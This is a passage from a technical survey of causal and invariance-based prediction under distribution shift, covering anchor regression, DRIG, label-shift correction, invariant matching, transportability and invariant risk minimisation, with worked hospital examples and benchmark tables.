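$$T(g) = \int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R_g\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R_g]\,P\big(g(X) \le s\big)\Big)^2\, dP_g(s),$$

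where P_g is the distribution of the predictions. It is zero exactly when the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. The method minimises E[R_g] + λT(g), where λ plays a similar role to γ.

The assumption allows the covariates to include effects of Y, since ε need not be independent of every covariate. But it fails if severity varies more among heavily exposed patients than among others. The causal predictor then has a positive penalty, and a large λ would move the estimate away from it.

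Other predictors may also have zero penalty. To single out the causal one, Yang and colleagues assume that every zero-penalty predictor makes predictions uncorrelated with ε. This generally cannot be tested with a single dataset, and the hospital example violates it. All variables in the example are normally distributed, so at c = 1 the residual of 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 is independent of both covariates. This predictor therefore has zero penalty, and the method chooses it for every λ.

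The method can succeed when the noise is not normal. In one simulation, the covariates were a cause and an effect of Y, and each noise distribution had two peaks. Least squares had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, but between 8.93 and 13.86 when the mechanism generating the effect changed. The method had an error of about 4.0 throughout, the same as the causal predictor.

For a finite λ, the penalised loss also bounds the risk under certain reweightings of the patients. These reweightings change the distribution of X but leave the distribution of Y given X fixed, whereas DRIG covers some changes in the distribution of Y given X. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the penalty within each real environment and add it to DRIG's objective.

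### Tests on gene perturbations

All these methods have been tested on data from the same experiment, in which researchers suppressed one gene at a time in human retinal cells and then measured gene activity. The task is to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others.

Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 control cells and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a different one of the ten genes suppressed. They tested the predictors on environments in which a gene outside those ten was suppressed, choosing from hundreds the 50 where a regression fitted to the control cells did worst. DRIG's worst-case error fell as γ rose and levelled off beyond about γ = 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its worst-case error was generally higher, which suggests that the differences in variance contain useful information.

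Yang and colleagues used the same setup to see how many training interventions each method needs. The table gives the largest error over the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random selections of training data:

| Training interventions | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | – | – | 0.74 | – |
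| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Synthetic environments help most when there are few real ones. With ten training interventions, DRIG alone does better than synthetic environments alone, and combining them is only about 0.01 better than DRIG. These figures show what each method could achieve with ideal tuning, because γ and λ were chosen using the test errors. With no training interventions, the best λ was always the largest value tried.

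Testing on the 50 hardest environments also favours methods designed for large shifts. Berarducci and colleagues tested on all 417 held-out environments. Their two training environments were the control cells and a pool of 1,120 cells, each with one of four covariate genes suppressed. Least squares had a lower error than causal regularisation in about 75% of the test environments. Most differences were small, but causal regularisation had larger advantages in a minority of cases. When they trained on only 100 cells per environment, causal regularisation did better in about 77% of the test environments. They attribute this to the greater sampling error of least squares in small datasets.

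The training data and methods differ, so this result does not contradict DRIG's success. But a method can reduce the largest errors and still make predictions slightly worse in most new environments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the largest errors are.

The reported gains in medicine are modest. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) predicts patients' creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead in datasets from hospitals not used for training. Values of γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% to 3% in some of these datasets, for both linear and nonlinear anchor regression.

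### When the set of shifts is wrong

The advantage of these methods over the causal predictor depends on whether they guard against the right shifts. Christiansen and colleagues prove two results about this for interventions on the covariates in their model Y := f(X) + ξ.

One result limits how far a better predictor can be from the causal function f. If the worst-case risk of g is no higher than that of f, then under every intervention i in the set considered,

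$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \le 4\operatorname{Var}(\xi).$$

This is because f has a root-mean-square error of exactly √Var(ξ) under every intervention, and g has at most that. The root-mean-square difference between their predictions is therefore at most 2√Var(ξ). When the causes explain nearly all the variation in Y, departing from the causal function gains little.

The other result covers a predictor chosen to minimise worst-case risk over one set of interventions and then used under another. Its worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if the new set lies inside the old one, but may be higher, even in linear models, if the new set contains interventions outside the old one.

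In the offset example, the analyst can underestimate the largest offset somewhat and still do better than the causal predictor. A predictor with parameter γ has the lowest worst-case risk for offsets up to √γ, but it beats the causal predictor for all offsets below √(2γ + 2). With γ = 4, these limits are 2 and about 3.2.

An unexpected kind of shift can increase the error even if γ is large enough for the expected kind. For example, in a hospital with no offset but a calibration of −1, the predictor for γ = 4 has an error of 1.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

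### Choosing γ

When no data from the new environment is available, *Causality-oriented robustness* recommends choosing γ from knowledge of the subject. For example, an engineer who expects offsets up to twice as large as those in the training hospitals would choose γ = 4. The levelling-off beyond γ = 5 in the gene data suggests that the exact value of γ may matter little for the worst case, but it can still matter for a particular new environment.

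Rothenhäusler and colleagues give anchor regression a statistical interpretation. If the covariates, the target and a single anchor A are jointly normal, the average error depends on the value of A, and anchor regression minimises a chosen percentile of these averages. Setting γ to 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, minimises their 95th percentile. This rule is sensible if future values of A come from the same distribution as past ones, but it doesn't cover larger shifts.

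Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the training data and evaluates it on the rest. They pick the value with the smallest stability penalty on the held-out data, rather than the smallest prediction error. In two of their simulations this selected the largest value they tried, 30, which suited those examples because the limit as γ grows was the causal predictor. But with plentiful data from hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2, the same criterion would favour predictors close to 2X1. For synthetic environments, Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from the data.

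Shen and colleagues propose a version of DRIG that uses a few observations from the new environment. It chooses γ and the environment weights so that the implied second moments match those in the new environment. It can use covariates alone, for instance when a hospital has admitted patients but does not yet know their outcomes. A more flexible version also adjusts the strength of protection separately for different covariates. In the gene data, both versions outperformed all the methods that used only training data, given a fairly small number of test cells with known target values. As that number grew, the flexible version lost its advantage over an ordinary regression fitted to the new environment.

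## When the environment changes the target's own mechanism

The case for the causal predictor assumes that no environment alters how Y arises. Suppose instead that hospitals differ in how strongly exposure raises severity, so that Y := aX1 + N_Y, where a depends on the hospital. The graph then has a direct arrow from E to Y, which conditioning on covariates cannot block, so no set of covariates is invariant. A causal predictor learned at a hospital where a = 1 has an error of 1 + (a − 1)² at other hospitals, which is 5 when a = 3. An environment that acts on a hidden cause H of severity creates the same problem, because no recorded covariate lies on the path E → H → Y.

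Covariates from the new hospital can help even before anyone there knows a patient's severity. If one of them is an effect of Y whose own mechanism has not changed, a change in Y usually changes the distribution of that effect.

### Correcting for label shift

The simplest case is label shift, where Y causes X and only the frequencies of Y change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, 2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. One week in January, it flags 5% of patients. The clinic wants to know how many patients really have pneumonia and how to correct the predictions.

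Let f be any classifier, and let C_ij be the probability, in the training environment, that f predicts class i and the true class is j. Let q_i be the share of new cases that f assigns to class i. The unknown weight w_j is the new frequency of class j divided by the old one. Since P(X | Y) has not changed, f makes the same mistakes within each class as before, and

$$q_i = \sum_j P(f(X) = i \mid Y = j)\,P^{\text{new}}(Y = j) = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = C^{-1}q.$$

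The weights then correct the predicted probabilities:

$$P^{\text{new}}(Y = j \mid x) = \frac{w_j\,P(Y = j \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\,P(Y = k \mid x)}.$$

Take the earlier test that is positive in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. In training, 10% of patients were ill. In a new hospital, 34% test positive. The equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.09 \\ 0.01 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{ill}} \\ w_{\text{healthy}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix},$$

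with solution w_ill = 3 and w_healthy = 0.78. So 30% of the new patients are ill, and the probability of illness after a positive test is 79% instead of 50%.

The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C is invertible and every class occurs in the training data. However, a weak classifier makes the estimate noisy. In the example, the estimated share of ill patients is the share of positive tests minus 0.1, divided by 0.8. With 100 new patients, the share of positive tests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.8 raises this to about 6 points for the share of ill patients. If the test were positive in 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 50 points.

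Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show that ignoring this uncertainty can make later predictions overconfident. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, sets of labels built with estimated weights contained the true label less often than the intended 90% of the time. The researchers instead compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and q, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight that fits all the intervals. The resulting ranges are valid for any sample size and are never wider than those from an earlier method that solves the equations with intervals in place of numbers.

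*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes another method, from 2002, for estimating the frequencies. The method starts from the training frequencies, corrects every new case's probabilities with the formula above, averages them to get new frequencies, and repeats. In the example, the estimated share of ill patients rises from 10% to 17.8%, then to 24.0%, and eventually approaches 30%.

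With more informative classifiers the two methods can differ. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) find in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the iterative method is more accurate in practice. They attribute this to the information lost when the confusion matrix C reduces each prediction to a single label. But the iterative method needs calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 for a class belong to that class. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it performs best when a separate step first corrects the classifier's calibration.

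Both methods assume label shift. Suppose 10% of patients are still ill, but a new test kit is positive in 40% of healthy people. Then 45% of patients test positive, and the equations put the share who are ill at 44%. An analyst can't detect this mistake from the result unless the result is impossible, such as the negative share that the equations give when fewer than 10% of patients test positive.

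### The invariant matching property

Label shift no longer describes the problem once the covariates include causes of Y. If a changes in Y := aX1 + N_Y, the distribution of exposure given severity changes too. Du and Xiang developed a method for linear models in which Y has both causes and effects among the covariates. Their example is

$$Y := aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 := Y + X_1 + N_3,$$

where X1, X2 and the two noises are independent and standard normal. Unlike in the scanner example, X2 is a cause of Y, and X3 is the effect. In an earlier paper, Du and Xiang, in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, draw the environment as a node with a single arrow, into Y, because only a changes.

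In an environment with a known a, there are two sources of information about Y. The causes give the estimate aX1 + X2, with error N_Y. The effect gives X3 − X1, with error N3. The errors are independent and have equal variance, so the best predictor is the average of the two estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2, X_3] = \tfrac12(aX_1 + X_2) + \tfrac12(X_3 - X_1).$$

This depends on a, which is unknown in a new environment. But one can predict X3 from X1 and X2 without any values of Y, and that regression also contains a:

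$$\mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_1, X_2] = (aX_1 + X_2) + X_1.$$

Solving for aX1 + X2 and substituting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2, X_3] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_1, X_2] - X_1 + \tfrac12 X_3.$$

The coefficients ½, −1 and ½ are the same for every a. The analyst learns them from the training environments, then fits the regression of X3 on X1 and X2 again in the new one. These are the errors after training, with the first two predictors learned at a = 1:

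| New value of a | Causal predictor, X1 + X2 | All covariates, ½X2 + ½X3 | Invariant matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The causal predictor does worst because it relies entirely on the mechanism that changed. The last column assumes enough unlabelled data to fit the new regression exactly. Estimating it from m new cases adds roughly 1/m to the error, so a hundred cases are plenty in this example but one is useless.

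The training data must come from at least two environments with different values of a. If a is always 1, then E[X3 | X1, X2] is 2X1 + X2, and ½X2 + ½X3 fits as well as the invariant formula. We cannot tell from the data which of the two will work when a changes.

Y also needs a child. Without X3, the distribution of the covariates does not depend on a, so two new environments could look identical but need opposite predictions. The child's mechanism must also stay fixed. If the new environment has X3 := Y + bX1 + N3, the regression identifies only the sum a + b, and the invariant formula's error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + (b − 1)². When environments may alter other covariates too, Du and Xiang require at least one child of Y whose mechanism is unchanged and which does not descend from a child whose mechanism changed.

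A change in the variance of N_Y is harder to handle, because it alters how much weight each source of information deserves. The relation

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_1, X_2] - X_1$$

still holds, so one can recover the new causal predictor. Its error is the new variance of N_Y.

In general, the invariant matching property holds if the best linear prediction of Y from some set of covariates equals a fixed multiple of the prediction of one covariate from others, plus a fixed linear combination of the covariates. The graph is usually unknown, so the algorithm tries every choice of these covariates, keeps the choices that fit all the training environments and predict well, and averages their predictions. There are 32,944 choices with 8 covariates and about 143 million with 15.

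### Tests of invariant matching

Du and Xiang simulated 500 random linear systems of nine variables, with five training and five test environments. The changes in the coefficients of Y were up to five times larger in the test environments. Invariant matching had lower errors than ordinary regression, while stabilised regression and anchor regression, which both assume these coefficients stay fixed, did no better than ordinary regression. When only the covariates changed, one version of invariant matching performed about as well as stabilised regression. In the earlier paper's simulations, invariant matching kept its advantage with only two training environments.

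The researchers also tested what happens when the one child that should stay fixed changes. Mild changes had little effect on the median error but made the errors much more variable.

On real data, they trained on five cities in the western United States and predicted COVID-19 cases in eight other places, most of them in the east. One competitor, the conditional invariance penalty, favours features whose distribution given Y is the same in all environments. The table gives average errors:

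| Test locations | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Stabilised regression | Conditional invariance penalty | Invariant matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with fewer cases | 0.168 | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| Four with more cases | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.624 | 0.506 |

Invariant matching beat ordinary regression in five of the eight test locations. In the first group, it leads only because of Manhattan, without which ordinary regression has the lower average. Stabilised regression found no stable set of covariates, which fits the suspicion that the mechanism behind case numbers differed between cities. The results are encouraging, but eight locations are too few to establish a general advantage.

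The method also works when E is continuous and each value occurs only once. In that case, Du and Xiang estimate both regressions with varying-coefficient models and look for a fixed relation between them. In their simulations, E ran from 0 to 1 in training and from 1 to 2 in testing, and the method again outperformed ordinary regression. This is another way to predict beyond the observed range. The analyst doesn't need to guess how a will continue to drift, because they can estimate its current value from the new covariates. But the method requires enough new covariate observations around each time, and this version assumes that the noise variance of Y is constant.

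### Combining mechanisms from several environments

An analyst who knows the graph may be able to replace a changed mechanism with one learned elsewhere. Suppose a new hospital has Y := X1 + N_Y and a scanner with c = 1. Hospital A has the same disease mechanism as the new hospital, but its scanner has c = 2. Hospital B has the same scanner as the new hospital, but its severity mechanism is Y := 3X1 + N_Y. The distribution of exposure may differ across all three hospitals.

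The selection nodes for hospital A point to exposure and the reading, so severity given exposure is the same in A and the new hospital. Those for hospital B point to exposure and severity, so the reading given severity is the same in B and the new hospital. The joint distribution in the new hospital is therefore

$$P^*(x_1, y, x_2) = P^*(x_1)\,P^A(y \mid x_1)\,P^B(x_2 \mid y).$$

Unlabelled data from the new hospital supply the first factor, and the two old hospitals supply the others. A formula like this is called a transport formula. It gives the best predictor and the risk of any other predictor f:

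$$P^*(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto P^A(y \mid x_1)\,P^B(x_2 \mid y), \qquad R^*(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[(Y - f(X_1, X_2))^2\big].$$

The best predictor is ½X1 + ½X2, with an error of 0.5 whatever the distribution of exposure. It is not the best predictor in either old hospital. If exposure has variance 1 in the new hospital, the best predictor from A has an error of 0.68 there, and the best predictor from B has an error of 1.5.

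The distribution of exposure matters if some patients have only a scanner reading. One must then average over exposure:

$$P^*(y \mid x_2) \propto P^B(x_2 \mid y) \sum_{x_1} P^*(x_1)\,P^A(y \mid x_1),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous exposure. If exposure has variance 4 in the new hospital, severity has variance 5 and the best predictor is 0.83X2. With variance 1 it would be 0.67X2.

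Hidden common causes make such formulas harder to obtain. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per group of variables linked by hidden causes, instead of one per variable. Jalaldoust and colleagues take a group's factor from a training environment only if every variable in the group has the same mechanism there as in the target environment.

### Bounding the risk when no formula exists

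If some factor is unavailable, the data and the graph may still give an upper bound on a predictor's risk in the new environment. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this partial transportability. They consider every collection of causal models, one for each environment, that fits the graph, reproduces the training distributions and shares the mechanisms that the selection nodes mark as unchanged. The bound is the predictor's largest risk over these collections.

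They first solve the problem for variables with finitely many values. Suppose X and Y are both binary, X affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both. Each case has a value of X and one of four response types: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Eight probabilities therefore describe any such model. Matching a training distribution and sharing a mechanism both put linear constraints on these probabilities, and the error rate is also linear in them, so linear programming finds the bound.

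For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues propose an algorithm called Neural-TR:

1. Split the target distribution into the factors given by the graph.
2. Estimate each factor that a training environment can supply, and hold it fixed.
3. Represent the mechanisms in the remaining factors by neural networks, using the same network wherever environments share a mechanism.
4. Adjust the networks to make the predictor's error in the new environment as large as possible while still fitting the training data.

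A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses the first to train a classifier. In each round, it finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from that environment, and retrains the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the datasets generated so far. It stops when a new environment no longer raises the error noticeably. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

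One test used the earlier example in which Y has ten causes, W shares a hidden cause with Y, and Z usually copies Y. The classifier that used the ten causes and W was wrong in 49% of cases in that example's new environment, but Neural-TR found a compatible environment where the same classifier was wrong in 90%. Causal Robust Optimization learned to predict Y from Z alone, with a worst-case error of 5%.

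Another test used coloured images of digits, where the task is to say whether the digit is at least five. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and could have any relation to it in the new one. These are the worst-case errors:

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Training for the worst of the two training environments | 90% |
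| Invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features that need the same classifier in every environment | 65% |
| Causal Robust Optimization | 25% |

A classifier trained on uncoloured images also has an error of 25%, so the last method learned to ignore colour. It had an advantage over the other methods because only it was given a graph showing which mechanism might change.

The search for the worst case can also fail to find it. In a binary problem like the one above, the first training environment shares the mechanism of Y with the target environment, and the second shares that of X. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 18% for the classifier that predicts the opposite of X, but the constraints allow an error of 91%. From the equations of the example, Y is 0 in 77% of cases in the first environment, and X is 1 in 14% of cases in the second. Suppose that X has virtually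 no effect on Y, and that the hidden variable produces the association between them. Then the same percentages hold in the target environment. If all the cases with X = 1 are among those with Y = 1, X equals Y in 91% of cases, and the classifier is wrong in all of them. A predictor can do at least as badly as the error found by gradient search, but that error is a safe upper bound only if the search has reached the true maximum.

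The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If severity arises differently in the new hospital than in every training hospital, and nothing limits the difference, no data from the training hospitals can rule out a very large error. A useful bound then requires either unlabelled data from the new hospital, as in the matching method, or a limit on how much the mechanism can change.

### Hidden causes of the target

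Invariance can hold even when Y has a hidden cause. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* assumes that no environment acts on Y or on the hidden variables. Under this assumption, if a hidden variable lies between exposure (X1) and severity (Y), as in X1 → H → Y, one can leave it out and treat exposure as a direct cause. The distribution of severity given exposure is still invariant.

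If H affects both X1 and Y, only the causal function and the noise distribution are invariant. In the earlier example with X1 := H + N_X and Y := X1 + H + N_Y, raising the variance of N_X from 1 to 3 lowers the regression slope from 1.5 to 1.25, but the distribution of Y − X1 stays the same.

A test that fits an ordinary regression would therefore reject the true parents. The paper's alternative uses instrumental variables to allow for the hidden common causes, then checks whether the residuals have the same covariances in every environment. On simulated data with two targets, eight covariates, five hidden variables and two environments, it found the correct parents in 92% of 50 runs, while the version that ignored hidden common causes did so in 18%.

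They also applied both versions to measurements of 11 molecules in immune cells, with two of them, P38 and Erk, as joint targets. The simpler version selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as parents. When the researchers hid Jnk, PKC and Akt failed its test but passed the test in the version with instruments (p = 0.55). This result is consistent with Jnk being a common cause of PKC and P38, but it is weak confirmation because the researchers chose the instruments from an existing network of the same molecules, and a set of parents can also pass because the test lacks power.

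None of this helps if the environment acts on H itself. Suppose that average exposure in a new hospital is 2 units higher than before. If N_X has risen by 2, average severity rises by 2. If H has risen by 2, average severity rises by 4, because H also affects severity directly. Exposure has the same distribution in both cases, so exposure data alone cannot distinguish them. Recording another effect of H would help, provided that effect's mechanism has not changed, because the effect would shift only in the second case.

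### Transport without a known graph

Lelova and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to predict the effect of a treatment T on its patients without knowing the causal graph. It has ordinary records of treatments and outcomes, and results from a randomised trial in another population. Their method looks for a set Z of covariates, all measured before treatment, such that

$$P^{\text{trial}}(Y \mid do(T), Z) = P^{\text{hospital}}(Y \mid T, Z),$$

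where do(T) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment. The equality holds if Z meets two conditions. Given Z, the treatment must have the same effect in both populations, and no other common cause may link treatment and outcome in the hospital's records. The converse requires an assumption, because a difference between the populations could exactly cancel the bias in the records.

For each candidate set, the method calculates how well the hospital's records predict the trial's outcomes, compared with a model that doesn't use the records. It converts this into a probability that the set is valid, starting from even odds. Lelova and colleagues prove that if any valid set exists, one lies within the Markov blanket of Y, so the method only has to search those covariates. If the best set has a probability of one half or less, the method returns no estimate.

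To see whether the method detects a change in the outcome's own mechanism, they used data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers. They altered spending in one part of the data, with a larger change for some customers, so that no set of covariates was valid. When the larger change affected 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with 50 experimental cases. When it affected 15%, the method rejected the full set in 5 runs with 50 cases and in 10 runs with 1,000. A competing test with a strict tolerance rejected it in 9 runs with 50 cases and in all 20 with 1,000. The method can therefore miss a change confined to a small group.

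The method may also return nothing when a good answer exists. If a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome in the hospital, the records are biased and give different results from the trial, even though the trial's results may apply to the hospital's patients. Without the graph, the method can't distinguish biased records from a real difference between the populations.

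## When the causal variables are not measured

The methods so far look for invariant sets among recorded covariates, such as exposure and a scanner reading. But image data consists of thousands of pixels, and text data of strings of words. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that causal relations hold between the things an image shows, not between its pixels.

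The same difficulty arises in the hospital example if the hospitals store only two mixtures, W1 = X1 + X2 and W2 = X1 − X2, and differ in both exposure and calibration. No subset of {W1, W2} is invariant, so invariant causal prediction finds no causal predictors. But (W1 + W2)/2 equals exposure, and the distribution of severity given exposure is the same in every hospital. The analyst therefore has to learn a function Φ of the raw data, called a representation, instead of selecting covariates.

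### The latent graph

Researchers usually assume that unmeasured, or latent, variables lie behind the data:

$$E \to Z_s \to Y \to Z_u \leftarrow E, \qquad X := g(Z_s, Z_u).$$

The stable features Z_s cause Y, while the unstable features Z_u depend on both Y and the environment. In photographs of cows and camels, Z_s might be the animal's shape and Z_u the background. Perhaps 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The graph is the same as in the hospital example, but the analyst sees only X. As before, Y ⊥ E | Z_s, so a representation that recovers Z_s can be used to predict Y in new environments.

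The graph makes several assumptions:

- The environment does not act on Y directly, and no hidden cause links Y to Z_s.
- The function g is the same in every environment.
- X contains enough information to recover Z_s.

In some versions of the graph, the arrows differ. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) let Y cause both the stable and the environment-dependent features, and note that their data could equally have come from a model in which the stable features cause Y.

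### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation Φ and a final classifier w. They require a single w to be the best possible choice on top of Φ in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. Checking the constraint requires solving another minimisation in each environment, so the problem has two levels. With squared error, the best w is the mean of Y given Φ(X), so the constraint requires this mean to be the same in all environments wherever their values of Φ(X) overlap. The spread of Y given Φ(X) may still differ between environments, so the constraint is weaker than Y ⊥ E | Φ(X).

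Solving this directly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in three steps:

1. They restrict w to linear functions and replace the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but it behaves badly. If Φ contains a tiny multiple of an unstable feature, the best classifier compensates with a huge coefficient, so the penalty jumps just where the feature disappears.
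2. They therefore penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly.
3. Halving Φ and doubling w gives the same predictor, so training could shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. To prevent this, they fix w at 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor.

The result is the version that people use, known as IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

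The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Three linear predictors have zero penalty in hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2: 0, the causal predictor X1, and −0.5X1 + 0.5X2. The causal predictor has an error of 1 in each hospital, while −0.5X1 + 0.5X2 has errors of 1.5 and 0.5. Both total 2, so the objective has the same value for both predictors, although −0.5X1 + 0.5X2 has an error of 6.5 in a hospital with c = −1. This predictor also satisfies the original constraint, because the mean of severity given its prediction equals the prediction in both hospitals. Adding a third hospital with a different calibration rules it out.

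Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in linear models, invariance across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments extends to all others. Here d is the number of covariates and r is the number of independent combinations of them that Φ retains. For the two hospital covariates and r = 1, this comes to three environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

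Their best-known experiment introduced the coloured digits. The researchers flip each label (whether the digit is at least five) at random in 25% of cases. Colour agrees with the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
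| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The new method largely ignored colour, but the comparison with ordinary training was biased in its favour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by its performance in the test environment, and chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

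### How many environments are needed

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which Y is 1 or −1 and every latent feature is normally distributed around a multiple of Y. For the unstable features, these multiples change with the environment. If g is linear and there are d_u unstable features, invariant risk minimisation finds the right predictor when it has more than d_u environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_u or fewer, the solution generally relies on unstable features. (The hospital example is a regression in which a coefficient changes, so this count does not apply to it.)

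Suppose there are two unstable features with variance 1. Their means are Y and 2Y in one environment, and 2Y and Y in the other. Their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both environments, so a classifier that uses the sum satisfies the constraint. It has a lower loss than one that uses stable features alone, so it scores better on the objective. In a new environment where the means are −Y and −2Y, the sum has mean −3Y and is evidence for the wrong label. In general, each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and a solution exists until the equations outnumber the unstable features. Images may have thousands of unstable features, and datasets seldom have that many environments.

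For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. It matches the right predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it uses all features for nearly every input, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. If the unstable associations are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The construction proves that the objective does not exclude such predictors, although training a real network might not produce one.

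### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With the original percentages, the linear version of the constraint selects the right predictor. They then make shape the stronger signal. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases everywhere, and colour agrees in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training environments. The table gives half the mean squared error, with labels coded as 1 and −1:

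| Predictor | Colour agrees in 80% | Colour agrees in 75% | New environment: colour agrees in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original two-level objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear version relies on colour more than ordinary training does. Its penalty is zero because rescaling its predictions would not help in any environment, but the mean label for a given prediction still varies between environments. Adding any number of training environments where colour agrees with the label in more than 72% of cases would not change which predictor is chosen. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured images with these percentages, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally badly.

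The original objective also has problems. Several predictors may be truly invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss may have a higher loss elsewhere. If sampling error shifts the percentages in three environments by as little as half a point, the linear constraint may leave only the useless predictor 0.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result for data with finitely many possible values. Suppose a numerical parameter determines the distribution in each environment through an analytic function, whose behaviour on any short interval fixes its behaviour everywhere. Then a representation that satisfies the original constraint in almost any two environments satisfies it in all of them. A continuous function is not enough, even with infinitely many training environments, because the relationship may start to change outside the observed range.

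Later researchers proposed many repairs. By 2022, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* could cite several empirical studies in which IRMv1 was unreliable.

### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for such methods. Its first release had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training. The authors held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training matched or beat the other methods. On four standard datasets, it also exceeded the best published averages by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Larger networks may explain part of that lead, but the nine algorithms were compared under the same conditions.

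The way of choosing settings matters greatly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on unused data from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time and choose the settings that do best on the omitted ones.
- Use data from the test environment, which they do not accept as a valid benchmark.

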